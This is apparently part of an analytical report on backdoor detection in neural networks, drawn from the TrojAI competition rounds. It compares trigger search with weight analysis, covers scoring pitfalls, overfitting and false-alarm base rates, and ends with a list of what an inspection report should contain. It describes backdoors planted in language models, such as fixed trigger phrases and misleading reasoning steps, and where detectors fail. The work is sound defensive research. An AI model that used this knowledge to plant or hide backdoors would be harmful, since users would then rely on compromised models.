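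| Model | Truth | Probability of a backdoor | Penalty | Probability after clipping | Penalty after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Backdoored | 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | Backdoored | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| C | Clean | 0.98 | 3.91 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| D | Clean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.98 | | 0.65 |

The last two columns show the effect of clipping all probabilities to a moderate range, a trick the teams soon learned. Clipping improves the cross-entropy here but lowers the AUC to 0.75, because the detector no longer distinguishes C from A and B. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy the strictly harder measure, but this example shows that a change can improve one score and worsen the other.

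The teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the programme eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC suits a competition, but a user who has to accept or reject a model also needs a threshold, which AUC doesn't provide.

### Results for trigger search

Under trigger search, the final report lists results for teams from Purdue University, Indiana University Bloomington and the research institute SRI. Members of the Purdue team developed K-Arm, PICCOLO, ODSCAN and BAIT. The table gives the three teams' AUCs.

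| Round | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Images, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Images, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Images, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Text, five rounds, 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 (one round) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Images, September 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
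| Reward-trained agents, two rounds, 2023 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Purdue's results in the four early image rounds are the best evidence that trigger search works on models trained by other people. These results were not due to luck. In the February 2021 round, the ten Purdue submissions that were good enough for the testers' later analysis had an average AUC of 0.90.

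The Indiana team did far worse in three of these rounds, so the details of the method matter. Its detector was also overconfident in August 2020. Its AUC was 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, the same as that of a detector that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2%.

The table shows selected successes from 17 of the 25 detection rounds. The teams helped write the report's technical chapters, and the chapter on trigger search says the method achieved acceptable results in "more than half" of the rounds. "Acceptable" evidently includes an AUC of 0.61.

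The missing rounds include the second one on large language models, from October 2024, where every detector scored below 0.6. The perfect scores in the first language-model round came from an easier test. Its backdoors paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models had practically memorised both. One model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given just the word "mercury". The testers later designed backdoors with less rigid effects, such as a correct answer that leads into an advertisement for an invented product.

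The first round also had only 12 hidden models. If half of them were clean, a detector that guessed would rank every backdoored model above every clean one less than once in 900 tries, so the scores were very unlikely to be luck. But even with no false alarms on six clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level.

Some entries don't strictly search for a trigger. BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead. SRI's method for language models measures how strongly the beginning of a text predicts the rest, because an unusually strong link suggests the model has memorised the text. For reward-trained agents, SRI measured how much each part of an observation influences the agent's decisions and passed the results to a trained classifier. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't explicit trigger inversion.

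Even a method that searches for triggers may depend on labelled examples. TopoTrigger, an SRI method for images, recovers several compact patches per model and then uses a trained classifier to judge their shape, colour and effect. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models. An inspector with one suspect model and no examples can't expect such a method to perform as well as it did in TrojAI.

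### Comparison with weight analysis

The main alternative in the programme was weight analysis, which looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights without running the model. One version, much like DFBScanner, learns from simple weight statistics of labelled clean and backdoored models. The linear version in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions* subtracts the weights of a reference model, picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the labelled examples, and combines them in a weighted sum.

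Weight analysis needs reference models but no clean inputs. The table compares the two approaches' AUCs in rounds where the final report gives results for both, excluding the agents.

| Round | Best trigger-search entry | Linear weight analysis | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| Images, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
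| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | – | 0.72 |

Weight analysis was clearly better in the last image round. It also did well in two rounds for which the report lists no trigger search, with AUCs of 0.99 on malicious-PDF detectors and up to 0.97 on question answering. Computing the weight statistics took only about five seconds per PDF detector.

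Trigger search was clearly better in the second object-detection round. The models had three different designs and used varied datasets, and the teams had only 121 labelled examples, or about 40 per design. That is little data for a classifier that learns from examples, while ODSCAN can search for a trigger in each model separately.

How the supplier trained the model also matters. If all models start from the same public weights, a backdoor shows up as an unusual difference from those weights. Models trained from random weights have no common starting point, and their neurons are in arbitrary order, so neurons at the same position in two networks do different things.

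Sorting the weights in each layer by size partly solves this. It raised the linear method's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from random weights. But sorting discards information about where each weight was. It lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 on TrojAI's question-answering models, which started from public weights.

Reese and colleagues add that weight analysis gets harder as models grow, because a large network can spread a backdoor over many weights. Weight analysis also gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, not a trigger that an inspector could test or show to a supplier. They suggest screening models by their weights first, then using a trigger search to check the suspicious ones.

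### Overfitting and sensitivity

By submitting repeatedly, the teams could have tuned their detectors to the hidden test models. The testers used a holdout set to check for this and found no sign of it. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), their message at the end of the first round, reports that several teams also met the success criterion on the holdout models. In the February 2021 round, scores on the test and holdout sets were similar.

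Many detectors overfit the published examples. The Purdue team's second to fourth submissions in February 2021 did very well on the examples and poorly on the hidden models. Its fifth submission did worse on the examples but better on the hidden models, and met the target.

Detectors also did better on types of models their developers had already seen than on new ones. The testers ran the detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Purdue's detectors from August 2020 did poorly on the models from February 2021, but its February 2021 detectors did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on those from December. A customer's model is more like one from the next round, for which nobody has published examples.

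To find out which models were hard to judge, the testers fitted a decision tree to each of the better detectors in each round, predicting the detector's performance from properties of the model it inspected. Network design and dataset mattered little in most rounds, but the number of classes mattered more. In the September 2022 round, detectors correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others. In the February 2023 round, they correctly judged 73% of models with fewer than six classes and 83% of the rest.

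This is consistent with the problems outlier tests have when there are few classes, although some of these detectors analysed weights and didn't use an outlier test. In September 2022, backdoors triggered by a colour filter over the whole image were easier to detect than those triggered by polygons, which is surprising because a search for small patches should find polygons more easily. The mixture of detectors may explain this result too.

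The testers are cautious about these patterns, and some of them conflict. For example, less accurate object detectors were harder to judge in one round, but more accurate ones were harder in the next. The February 2021 round had only about 300 hidden models to represent some 900 million possible combinations of properties.

A detector's own settings can matter just as much. The testers asked teams to declare the valid range of every setting so that they could rerun a detector with other values. On the question-answering models, for example, leaving out the reference model lowered the linear weight method's AUC from 0.97 to 0.90. BAIT was more robust. When the testers revised the first round on large language models, it scored 1.00 again at the first attempt, without adjustment.

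### Other benchmarks

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge also withheld the answers for its test models. It had four image tasks, with 250 published models for each. The developers of linear weight analysis didn't have those answers, so they tested their method on published models they had set aside. The digit result above is therefore not from a blind test.

BackdoorBench, a general benchmark from 2022, and BackdoorLLM, which covers language models, are public benchmarks that let researchers compare methods under the same conditions, which removes one cause of conflicting results. BackdoorLLM provides a standard way to train and evaluate backdoored language models, with attacks through poisoned data, edited weights, altered activations and misleading reasoning steps. But developers can tune a detector on public test cases, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a good score on hidden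 models. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how stealthy backdoors are, still cites BackdoorBench.

### What an alarm means to a user

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half of the models had a backdoor, about 90% of its alarms would be correct. If a company used it to screen 10,000 downloaded models, of which 1% had a backdoor, it would catch 90 backdoored models and wrongly flag 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

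| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct because, although the detector is as good as before, there are now 99 clean models for every backdoored one. An alarm still raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 8%, which can justify a closer look but not an accusation against the supplier. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

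These error rates are also better than Purdue's results in the early image rounds suggest. If the scores of clean and backdoored models are normally distributed with equal spread, detecting 90% of backdoored models with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUC of 0.965. With an AUC of 0.91, a threshold that flags 10% of clean models would catch only 73% of backdoored ones, and about 7% of the alarms in the example would be correct.

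For half of the alarms in this pool to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of the backdoors would need a false alarm rate below about 0.9%. Establishing that rate at 95% confidence would take about 330 clean models, even if the detector raised no false alarms on them. The largest test set in TrojAI had 504 models, roughly half of them clean.

Requiring two detectors to agree could help. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, both will flag 81 of the backdoored models and 99 of the clean ones, so 45% of joint alarms are correct. But their errors often coincide, because a natural trigger can cause false alarms in several detectors at once. If both wrongly flag the same 5% of clean models, only 14% of joint alarms are correct.

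Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who were among the testers, used a more elaborate combination of detectors. They took each team's best submission in a round and trained a collection of decision trees to predict from the scores whether a model had a backdoor. None of the other standard techniques they tried, including small neural networks, did better. But such a combination has to be trained on models already known to have a backdoor or not, and it has the same problem with unfamiliar models.

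### What an inspection report should state

Accuracy alone can be misleading when backdoors are rare. In the pool above, a program that called every model clean would be 99% accurate while missing every backdoor. Sun and colleagues found the same problem at the level of classes. A model has so few target classes that most detectors had high accuracy even though they often missed them. They recommend looking at the share of backdoors detected. The example above shows that a user also needs the false alarm rate.

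A useful report would therefore include the following.

- What the inspector had: weights or only query access, how many clean inputs, and any reference models.
- The kinds of trigger that the search could have found, including the largest size and whether it covered individual source classes.
- For every class, the size of the recovered trigger and its success rate on held-out inputs, along with the number of starting points.
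- The threshold for an alarm, who chose it, and on which models.
- Detection and false alarm rates on models of the same design and task, with the number of models behind each rate. If the inspector has only published figures for other models, the report should say so.
- The assumed share of backdoored models among those from similar sources, and the probability of a backdoor that follows from it. This share is usually a guess, so it makes sense to give the result for several values.
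- After an alarm, the recovered trigger itself and the evidence on whether somebody planted it.
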